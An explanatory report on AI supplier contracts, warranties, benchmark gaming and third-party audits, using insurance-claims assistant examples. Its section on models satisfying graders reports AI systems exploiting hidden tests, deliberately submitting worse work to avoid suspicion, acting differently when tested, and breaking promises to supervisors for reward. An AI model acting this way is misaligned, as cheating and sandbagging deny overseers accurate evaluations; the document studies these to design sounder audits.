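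The buyer then asks each supplier to accept the 2% clause and to refund the year's fees if its assistant fails both a test and one retest. For simplicity, this example assumes that neither supplier repairs anything between the two tests.

| | Better assistant | Worse assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 1.5% | 3% |
| Yearly profit without the clause | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of failing both tests | 2% | 78% |
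| Expected refund | $11,000 | $470,000 |
| Expected yearly profit with the clause | $139,000 | −$220,000 |

Only the better supplier can afford to accept, so acceptance is good evidence of quality. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, a survey of the economic literature, gives the general condition. If c is the cost of supply, f the chance of a payout and R its size, the good supplier can undercut the bad one under the same warranty when

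c(good) + f(good) × R < c(bad) + f(bad) × R

Here the left side is about $461,000 and the right side about $820,000. If the refund were only $50,000, the worse supplier would expect to pay $39,000 and could comfortably accept the clause, so the buyer would learn nothing from its acceptance. At these prices, the refund has to exceed about $320,000 to keep the worse supplier out.

Michael Spence built a model of this kind in 1977, in which competing sellers with better products offer larger warranties and buyers know how warranties relate to quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) does not rely on either assumption. It first considers a single seller who can make statements at no cost that anyone can verify later. Suppose the seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100, but buyers don't. If the seller says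 "at least six", buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they can infer that there are none. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement, the seller does best by stating the exact number. Where quality is too costly to describe, a warranty against a visible failure can have the same effect, because buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of low quality.

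By this reasoning, a buyer should distrust a supplier that advertises a 1.4% error rate but will not promise 2%. That is often right, but the seller in Grossman's model knows its own quality, while a supplier that has never seen the buyer's files doesn't know what its error rate on them will be. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to promise accurate outputs, and that doesn't mean their models are the worst on the market. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often, and gave the example of burglar-alarm companies, which don't insure their customers against theft.

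A partial warranty can be better for both sides than a full one, partly because buyers also influence failures. Wehrt gives the example of a car engine, which needs both a competent manufacturer and a sensible driver. A full warranty would leave the driver with little reason to take care. Similarly, a full warranty on an AI assistant would leave the buyer with little reason to take care with the scans and policy database it depends on.

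A promise also reveals little if a bad supplier doesn't expect to pay. Golding points out in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* that models such as Spence's assume all buyers claim under their warranties. If the buyer were only 25% likely to run the tests and enforce the clause, the worse supplier's expected refund would fall to about $118,000. It could accept the clause and still expect to make about $132,000. Unless an insurer backs the promise, a start-up with little money can also promise a refund it could never pay. Buyers can undermine the signal too. Wehrt shows that customers who greatly underestimate how often products fail may choose the worse firm's cheap product, sold without a warranty.

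According to Wehrt, the literature on warranties concentrates on manufacturing flaws, which affect some of the units sold, because a seller that knew of a design flaw would not offer a warranty. An AI assistant's faults are more like design flaws, since every customer uses much the same software. A supplier that has misjudged the assistant's error rate could owe refunds to fifty customers in the same month. Even a supplier with a good product might refuse the clause for that reason.

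### Work that the test does not reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a strong reward for one measured task can make a buyer worse off. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good writing and speaking.

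In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. The best reward per unit of measured effort is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The C terms describe how the worker's costs change with effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The variable r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement.

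If the supplier of the claims assistant doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the formula's denominator is one. Suppose an extra hour reducing test errors is worth $100 to the buyer, an extra hour making explanations clearer is worth $80, and each extra hour on errors takes half an hour away from explanations. The best reward for reducing errors is then $60 an hour (100 − 80 × ½). If an hour on explanations is worth $200 instead, the best reward is zero, even though an hour on errors is still worth $100. If the supplier dislikes risk, the luck involved in test results reduces the best reward further, and a 500-file test involves plenty of luck.

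Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward or penalise builders according to when they finish, while contracts for home renovation rarely do, even though renovation delays are frequent and can be very disruptive. They suggest that commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality. A homeowner who penalised delay might get the kitchen on time, but the builder might take less care over the details. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline hard to enforce. Both explanations fit AI contracts fairly well.

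The 2% clause has similar gaps. It doesn't measure how quickly the assistant answers, whether a handler can follow its reasoning, or how well it protects customers' data. It also counts a $50 mistake and a $500,000 mistake as one error each, so the supplier has reason to fix whichever errors are easiest.

Safety tests probably leave out even more. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm. A supplier that must pass such a benchmark would have a strong reason to prevent the listed failures and a much weaker one to look for others.

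Rewarding the score does not reduce other work if C₁₂ is negative, because effort on one task then makes the other easier. The best reward is also higher in that case. For example, a supplier that cleans up its policy database to reduce test errors will probably improve its explanations too. A binding result is therefore most likely to help when the test covers most of what the buyer values, or when the work needed to pass also improves the rest. It must also involve a payment that a bad supplier would expect to make. A binding result is most likely to do harm when the important qualities are hard to measure and the supplier can save money by neglecting them. A modest refund with the prospect of renewal may then work better than a large refund, because a supplier that wants next year's contract has to care about the handlers' general opinion.

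Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The buyer could use the 2% clause for broken-windscreen claims, and pay a different firm, or its own staff, a fixed fee to handle disputed injury claims.

### Better scores without a better product

Neglecting unmeasured work is legal and often unconscious, but some people cheat deliberately. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

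The most detailed evidence on AI scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a standard statistical model to turn the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and thought the site was treating it unfairly. They disclose this, and much of their evidence doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

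They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in this way shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Each score includes some luck, so the best of several is on average too high:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places through luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

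An assistant with a true error rate of 3% has about an 11% chance of passing the 2% clause's 500-file test once. If its supplier runs ten such tests in private, the supplier has about a 70% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can truthfully quote in its bid. The clause also gives the supplier thirty days to "pass another" test without limiting the number of attempts. With the first test and four weekly retests, the same assistant has a 46% chance of passing at least once without any repair. The clause should allow only one retest, or count the errors in all the tests together.

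**Training on material that resembles the test** also raises scores. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. Another AI model then judged each copy against a Meta model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The gains did not carry over to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Companies with access to one month's prompts also already have some of the next month's, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

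Training for the test can be legitimate. The third copy probably became more useful to people who ask questions like those Arena visitors ask. If the claims supplier trains its assistant on thousands of the buyer's old files, the buyer should benefit, as long as the test uses different files and future claims are similar. Such training misleads the buyer when the test differs from the job, as a public insurance quiz does, or when the training examples include the test files.

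A test can include too many easy cases even when the supplier is honest. Under the 2% clause, the test files come from those the buyer closed in the past year, and disputed claims take longer to close than simple ones. If the buyer is growing quickly or has just received thousands of flood claims, the closed files will be easier than the assistant's current work.

**A special configuration for the test** is sometimes the cheapest method. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the Arena's leaderboard may differ from the one customers can use. Meta, for example, entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation and released a different one. The claims supplier could run its assistant five times on every test file and submit the most common answer. At the model cost used earlier, 32 cents per file for each run, this would cost $800 for the test but $160,000 a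 year for the buyer's 100,000 files. Schedule A prevents this only if it states the number of runs per file and someone checks that the live system matches.

The study can't show how suppliers behave when they might owe a refund, because Chatbot Arena scores are not contract terms. Under a contract, a supplier has more to gain from each of these methods, but the buyer can also forbid them and claim compensation if the supplier uses them.

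### Models that learn to satisfy their graders

A model can also cheat on a test when nobody at the company wants it to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites two examples from this year. When the testing organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model made intermediate submissions containing concealed exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Anthropic reported a case in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

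A related problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change its behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only during official tests because engineers had written software to make them do so. A language model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone programming it. Testers also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

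Many clues could reveal to the claims assistant that it is being tested. The tester might remove customers' names, send all 500 files in one afternoon and never ask a follow-up question. Mixing the test files with live ones over several weeks would be safer because it would give the assistant fewer clues.

The main experiment by Højmark and colleagues concerns *reward-seeking*, the tendency of a model to do what it believes its grader rewards. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever the grader rewards look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader:

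1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred.
2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and the leadership wanted honesty. A second copy received documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish.
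4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The researchers compared an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would score well. The late version also showed the larger gap in a second test, which gave it an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

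The late version probably didn't just absorb the documents better. In separate experiments on programming style, the researchers also set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against each other. The gaps between them changed relatively little during training, while the gaps involving the grader grew. The effect also increased in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training that had taught it to cheat by tampering with its tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

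The results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI sold. They are still relevant to a supplier that wants to train an assistant to pass a contract test. Under the 2% clause, an answer is wrong if it omits an exclusion that applies, but not if it lists exclusions that don't. A supplier that used this rule as its training reward could unintentionally end up with an assistant that adds twenty exclusions to every answer, which would pass the test but waste a lot of the handlers' time.

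The buyer's position differs between the two kinds of gaming. The buyer can claim its refund after a failed test, whatever the cause. But if the assistant passes by exploiting the marking rule, the buyer may have no claim, and would struggle to prove fraud if the supplier did not know about the problem. The buyer would do better to limit irrelevant exclusions in the contract and ask whether the supplier used the contract's marking rule in training.

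### Whether liability discourages testing

A supplier that tests its product thoroughly may find problems that a customer can later use against it. Whether this discourages testing depends largely on what the supplier has promised. Under the 2% clause, it owes the refund if the assistant fails testing, whether or not the supplier knew of the problems, so it benefits from finding them early. If it privately finds a 3% error rate and reduces that to 1.5% before the official test, its expected refund falls from $470,000 to $11,000.

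Promises about what a supplier knows give it a reason to test less. A supplier that says it "knows of no material defects" can keep the statement true by not looking for any. One that must repair or disclose every red-team finding can save money by hiring the red team for three days instead of three weeks. Laws such as the False Claims Act limit this somewhat by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to tell whether a supplier kept a test short to avoid findings or because its testing budget was small.

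Either kind of promise is likely to discourage suppliers from publishing test results. A detailed red-team report gives customers' lawyers a list of failures to look for, and a supplier can avoid this by publishing nothing, even if it tests constantly.

Companies can also have their lawyers commission tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results out of court. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, its lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with regulators and about fifty employees. A cautious company could respond by asking for less in writing and showing it to fewer people, leaving out some who could have fixed the problem.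 An AI supplier would have similar trouble claiming privilege for tests it needs before every release.

This is good evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show that liability reduces the total amount of testing. Experience in medicine suggests that liability can produce useful information. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used it to improve medical practice. They credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while insurance became more widely available. The project used only claims that had already been resolved, so doctors and insurers had much less to lose by sharing the details.

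Aviation protects people who report problems early. NASA collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and removes identifying details before sharing them. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary database for AI incidents, along with mandatory disclosure of severe ones. This database would help suppliers learn from each other's failures, but the claims buyer could not learn from an anonymous report whether its own assistant was affected.

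A legal or contractual duty to disclose could fill that gap, though a broad one has drawbacks. Grossman argues that when sellers must disclose every "material" fact, buyers sue after anything goes wrong, and sellers protect themselves by disclosing so much that buyers struggle to find the facts that matter. Grossman sees a use for broad duties where buyers don't know what to ask, as with hidden defects in a house. Many buyers of AI are in that position, but a buyer that has agreed on the 2% clause can narrow its request to the date, version and result of every test the supplier has run on insurance claims in the past year.

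Singh and colleagues propose a similar rule for Chatbot Arena. The site would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and would limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. That would stop companies from hiding bad Arena results, but they could still move early tests elsewhere.

If a contract requires a supplier to disclose test results but not to test, the supplier has another reason not to test. If it requires testing but not disclosure, the supplier can hide failures. The claims buyer should therefore ask for both, for example a monthly test of 200 files with every result sent to the buyer. The buyer could also agree that a fault is not a breach if the supplier reports it within ten days and repairs it within thirty. The buyer would lose some refunds but would hear about many faults before they had affected a whole year of claims.

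## Who runs the test, and who pays the tester

The 2% clause leaves the test to "a tester chosen by both parties" but doesn't specify who pays. In most industries a company hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor then has a reason to please the company, even though buyers, insurers and regulators rely on the report.

### What an auditor's signature covers

Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant employs reviewers who must approve any answer that would pay out more than $10,000. An auditor could read the written procedure and confirm that the software holds those answers for approval. It could also check that 60 large payments from the past six months each have an approval on file, or put 50 answers with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. If the reviewers approve everything within eight seconds, the supplier would pass the first two checks, but the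 reviewers would catch none of the 50 errors.

The best-known attestation for software companies, SOC 2, mostly involves the first two kinds of work. An accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months to a year. A clean Type 2 report is good evidence that the supplier follows its own procedures, but it doesn't include an error rate for the assistant.

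Some auditors now combine the two kinds of evidence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, the insurance start-up, that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under the AIUC-1 standard. The certification includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so benefits from demand for them, but the pairing makes sense because it takes a test to measure how often the assistant is wrong and a review of records to check that the supplier properly documents its model changes.

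A buyer also needs to know what the auditor left out. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true, which can happen within days or weeks.

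For the 2% clause, a useful signed statement would be something like "We ran version 4.1 with the settings in Schedule A on 500 files we drew at random on 1 March, and we found nine wrong answers." A statement that the supplier "maintains appropriate processes for accuracy" could be true even if the assistant gets 6% of claims wrong.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify an auditor for filing false reports.

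In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that the regulator, auditors and plants all privately agreed that the audits were unreliable. One sign of this was that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the samples they reported.

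With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them in a new system:

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, about 24,000 rupees | From a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
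| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges carried out the re-checks, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The researchers also had them re-check a sample of plants still in the existing system to learn how honest that system was. For airborne particles, auditors in the existing system reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without standing out.

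Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better firms joining the new system. The same firms reported more honestly when they had no reason to please a paying client.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that plants cut pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

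The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but that comparison was not part of the randomised design. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. A tentative estimate put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

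Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes a system in which software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price for the audits. J-PAL puts the fall in emissions at 28%. The new guidelines also require re-checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

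### What carries over to AI audits

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest, and they also depend on developers for access to the models. Brundage and colleagues note that leading developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of control over the terms. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model, so it might soften its conclusions even if a charity funds it entirely.

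Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. Testing the claims assistant requires less specialized staff, mainly experienced claims handlers and someone who can run the software. The buyer and supplier could agree on five acceptable firms, draw one by lot, and each pay half the fee into a separate account before the test. They could keep the same tester for three years so that it doesn't have to relearn the policies each time, as long as neither side could dismiss it early over a bad result.

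A low price can also be a sign of a bad audit, as it was in Gujarat. Marking 500 answers takes 250 hours, which costs $20,000 at $80 an hour. A firm that offers to run the whole test for $5,000 is probably not reading the answers.

Re-checks should work better for AI than for factories, because a plant's emissions change between visits, while a second firm can mark the same stored answers. Re-marking a random 100 of the 500 answers would cost about $4,000, and any disagreement would come from the marking. The parties could pay the first firm a bonus if the two firms' marks agree, though they would have to hide the first firm's marks from the second.

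Honest testing will do little to improve the assistant if the result has no consequences. The 2% clause has an advantage over Gujarat's regulator here, because an eleventh error does have consequences. But a supplier whose assistant gets 10% of claims wrong, and who can't realistically reach 2%, may have less reason to improve than Gujarat's worst polluters did.

### When a buyer can sue the auditor

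Suppose the tester marks the files carelessly and reports nine errors when there were twenty. The buyer keeps the assistant, misses its chance to recover the year's fees, and pays out thousands of wrong claims. The buyer can sue the tester for breach of contract if it signed the tester's engagement letter. If only the supplier signed, the buyer needs another legal basis, and courts have been wary of providing one.

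The classic American case is *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). Accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent, and gave the company 32 signed copies to show to lenders. One lender relied on the balance sheet and lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because accountants could otherwise owe unlimited sums to people they had never heard of. But it allowed a fraud claim, which can cover an auditor who certifies figures without genuinely believing them.

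New York still takes a strict approach. Under *Credit Alliance v Arthur Andersen* (1985), the auditor must have known that a particular party intended to rely on the report for a particular purpose, and must have done something that linked the auditor to that party, such as dealing with them directly. Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. This rule protects a limited group of people whom the auditor intends to guide, or who the auditor knows will receive the report from its client, if they rely on it in the kind of transaction the auditor had in mind. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule for negligent misrepresentation in *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992).

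English law reaches a similar result. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who used its annual accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. An auditor is more likely to owe a duty if it knows its client will give the report to a specific buyer for a specific deal.

A tester that writes a report for the claims buyer's purchase could therefore be liable to that buyer in many places. Another insurance company that finds the same report on the supplier's website would probably have no negligence claim against the tester.

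The buyer must also prove that the tester was careless. A wrong result is not enough, because a bad assistant can pass a properly run test by luck. The buyer would need evidence such as mismarked answers, files that the tester never opened or a test of the wrong version. The buyer also has to show that it relied on the report, which is difficult if it signed the contract before the report arrived.

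Auditors of controls can also argue that nobody hired them to test the product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that made breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier made eight announced visits to PIP over about ten years. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants, but had to act once it had evidence that they might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. An AI auditor that only reviews a supplier's procedures could make a similar argument if the supplier's assistant proves unreliable.

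Auditors also limit their liability by contract. The engagement letter may cap damages at the fee, so a tester that charged $25,000 would owe no more than that for a mistake that cost its client $600,000. Auditors restrict who may use SOC 2 reports. An outsider who asks to read an audit report may first have to sign a letter agreeing not to rely on it, even though they wanted the report in order to rely on it.

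Courts do not enforce every limit on liability. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer, who had paid for the valuation. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable. A court would be less likely to reach that result for an insurance company with its own lawyers.

The claims buyer should therefore sign the engagement letter itself, or obtain a letter in which the tester accepts that the buyer will rely on the result. It should negotiate a cap closer to the $600,000 at stake and ask for proof of insurance, since many AI testing organisations are too small to pay that much. The supplier needs the same protection, because it could lose the year's fees if the tester marks correct answers as errors.

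Greater liability would give testers more reason to be careful, but it would raise their prices and might lead them to promise less. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, while warning against a "liability gap". A reasonable compromise would protect a tester that followed an agreed method but got an unlucky sample, and would not protect one that skipped the marking.

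### New institutions for independent audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) reports that its main idea is that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside audits of the most advanced AI effective and universal. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, and thinks customers and insurers could create demand for audits if governments do not require them.

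*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published with co-authors from dozens of organisations, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. A buyer who sees "independently audited" in a brochure should ask how much the auditor had to take on trust.

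Brundage and colleagues also list insurers, pools run by regulators, business customers and levies on the industry as possible ways to pay for testing, but they don't recommend any of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. Two of their co-authors work for AIUC, which sells insurance alongside its audits. That reasoning holds for tests done before the insurer sells a policy. But after a large loss, the insurer would benefit from a finding that the customer had broken its testing duties, so it should not control that investigation.

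Eight testing organisations, including AVERI, METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to work on shared standards.

Governments are now creating demand for audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. California will set standards for verification organisations and keep a register of AI auditors, and only registered auditors will be able to offer AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed the California laws in September. On 29 September, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.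 Desai points out that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified.

A register can exclude unqualified auditors, but Gujarat also certified its auditors, and they still filed false reports for the plants that paid them. None of these measures, as described, stops the company from choosing its auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what the assessor intends. An honest auditor can therefore produce a misleading number, particularly if the supplier chooses the cases or the assistant recognises the test.

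### A penalty for declaring an easy mix

The 2% clause requires test files drawn at random from the buyer's own claims. If the buyer refuses to share those files, someone has to declare the mix of claims so that the tester can assemble a similar set. Suppose the supplier declares it, since it runs the assistant and sees the incoming files. With the error rates used earlier, 1% on easy claims and 6% on hard ones, the assistant gets 3% wrong on the true mix of 60% easy and 40% hard claims. If the supplier instead declares 90% easy and 10% hard, the expected error rate in the test falls to 1.5% and the chance of passing rises from about 11% to 86%.

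deVadoss proposes charging the supplier for the difference between the mix it declared and the cases that later arrive. Each arriving case of type c produces a score:

S(q̂, c) = Σ_j (q̂_j − 1[c = j])²

Here q̂_j is the declared share of type j, and 1[c = j] is one for the type that arrived and zero for the others. Under the false declaration, an easy file scores 0.02 and a hard one 1.62, so the average over the true mix is 0.66. An honest declaration averages 0.48, the lowest average any declaration can achieve.

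The supplier pays a penalty rate λ times the average score. An honest supplier would then owe 0.48λ, which seems unfair, but the contract can deduct this part because it depends only on the real mix. The supplier would then pay

λ × Σ_j (declared share of type j − actual share of type j)²

For the false declaration, this is λ × (0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.18λ. If passing the test is worth V to the supplier and there are C types of case, deVadoss proves that a supplier acting in its own interest can hide at most this much failure:

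p̄(q*) − p̄(q̂) ≤ ½ × (p_max − p_min) × √(C × V / λ)

The left side is the true error rate minus the rate under the declared mix, and p_max and p_min are the error rates on the hardest and easiest types. Suppose a single test decides whether the supplier keeps $600,000, and λ is $6 million. The limit is then ½ × 0.05 × √0.2, or about 1.1 percentage points. Declaring 90% easy claims would cost the supplier $1.08 million and raise its expected payout from the test by only about $450,000.

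The supplier would still profit from a small lie. If it declares that 65% of the claims are easy, the penalty is $30,000, but its chance of passing rises from 11% to 19%, which is worth about $45,000. deVadoss shows that, outside special cases, some small exaggeration is profitable no matter how high the penalty is. The buyer therefore gets a limit on how much failure the supplier can hide, but no guarantee that the supplier will report honestly.

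In the 500 artificial settings described earlier, a penalty rate of ten times V reduced wrongful passes from about 46% to 0.2%, the same as under honest declarations. The deployer still misstated the mix in about 12% of settings, but by too little to matter much. Nobody has yet tried the penalty on a real deployment.

The penalty only works if someone independent can see the live cases and sort them into types. An honest supplier could also incur it. If a storm changes the mix to 40% easy and 60% hard claims, a supplier that truthfully declared 60% easy and 40% hard would owe $480,000. The buyer could also trigger the penalty deliberately by sending the assistant its hardest files. A fair contract would let the supplier update its declaration when the work changes, and would exclude changes made by the buyer from the penalty. The penalty therefore suits an outside supplier less well than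 a deployer that controls its own traffic, such as an insurance company declaring its mix of claims to its liability insurer.

### Sealed audits

Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder on that day. An AI model that recognises a test may also do better than usual. If a system's true failure rate is p, it recognises a share d of the test items, and it fails less often on those by a proportion ε, the test shows a failure rate of

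p × (1 − dε)

If the claims assistant gets 3% of files wrong, but recognises half the test files and fails 80% less often on those, its expected error rate on the test is 3% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 1.8%. It then seems to meet the 2% promise, and its chance of passing a 500-file test rises from 11% to about 71%.

deVadoss's remedy is to take the sample from live work without revealing which cases are in it. If the assistant handles 8,000 files a month, the audit could run as follows:

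1. Before the month begins, the auditor chooses 500 of the next 8,000 places in the queue at random.
2. The auditor combines this list with a secret random key, computes a short code from the two and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the list from the code, and the auditor can't later find a different list that matches it.
3. The assistant handles all 8,000 files as usual, and the buyer stores every answer.
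4. Independent experts mark the 500 chosen answers.
5. The auditor reveals the list and the key, so that anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the auditor did not swap any files.

The assistant can't detect which files the auditor chose, so it can't process them differently, and the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the live rate. The published code also protects the supplier from an auditor who might otherwise look through the results and pick the worst 500.

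deVadoss calculated how often a system with a true failure rate of 6% would wrongly pass an audit of 400 cases with a 5% threshold. If the system recognised every test item and failed 60% less often on those items, it would wrongly pass 74% of the time. With a sealed sample, it would wrongly pass 0.2% of the time. These results are exact calculations from the formula, not observations of a real model, and deVadoss suggests a trial with a working software agent as the next step.

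The design assumes that the assistant acts only on what it has already seen and on public information. If the experts start marking mid-month and question the assistant about its answers, they could reveal which files matter. Because the seal hides the files but not the month, a supplier that knew the audit would take place in March could use a more expensive model all month. The auditor should therefore spread the sample over the year or verify the configuration throughout.

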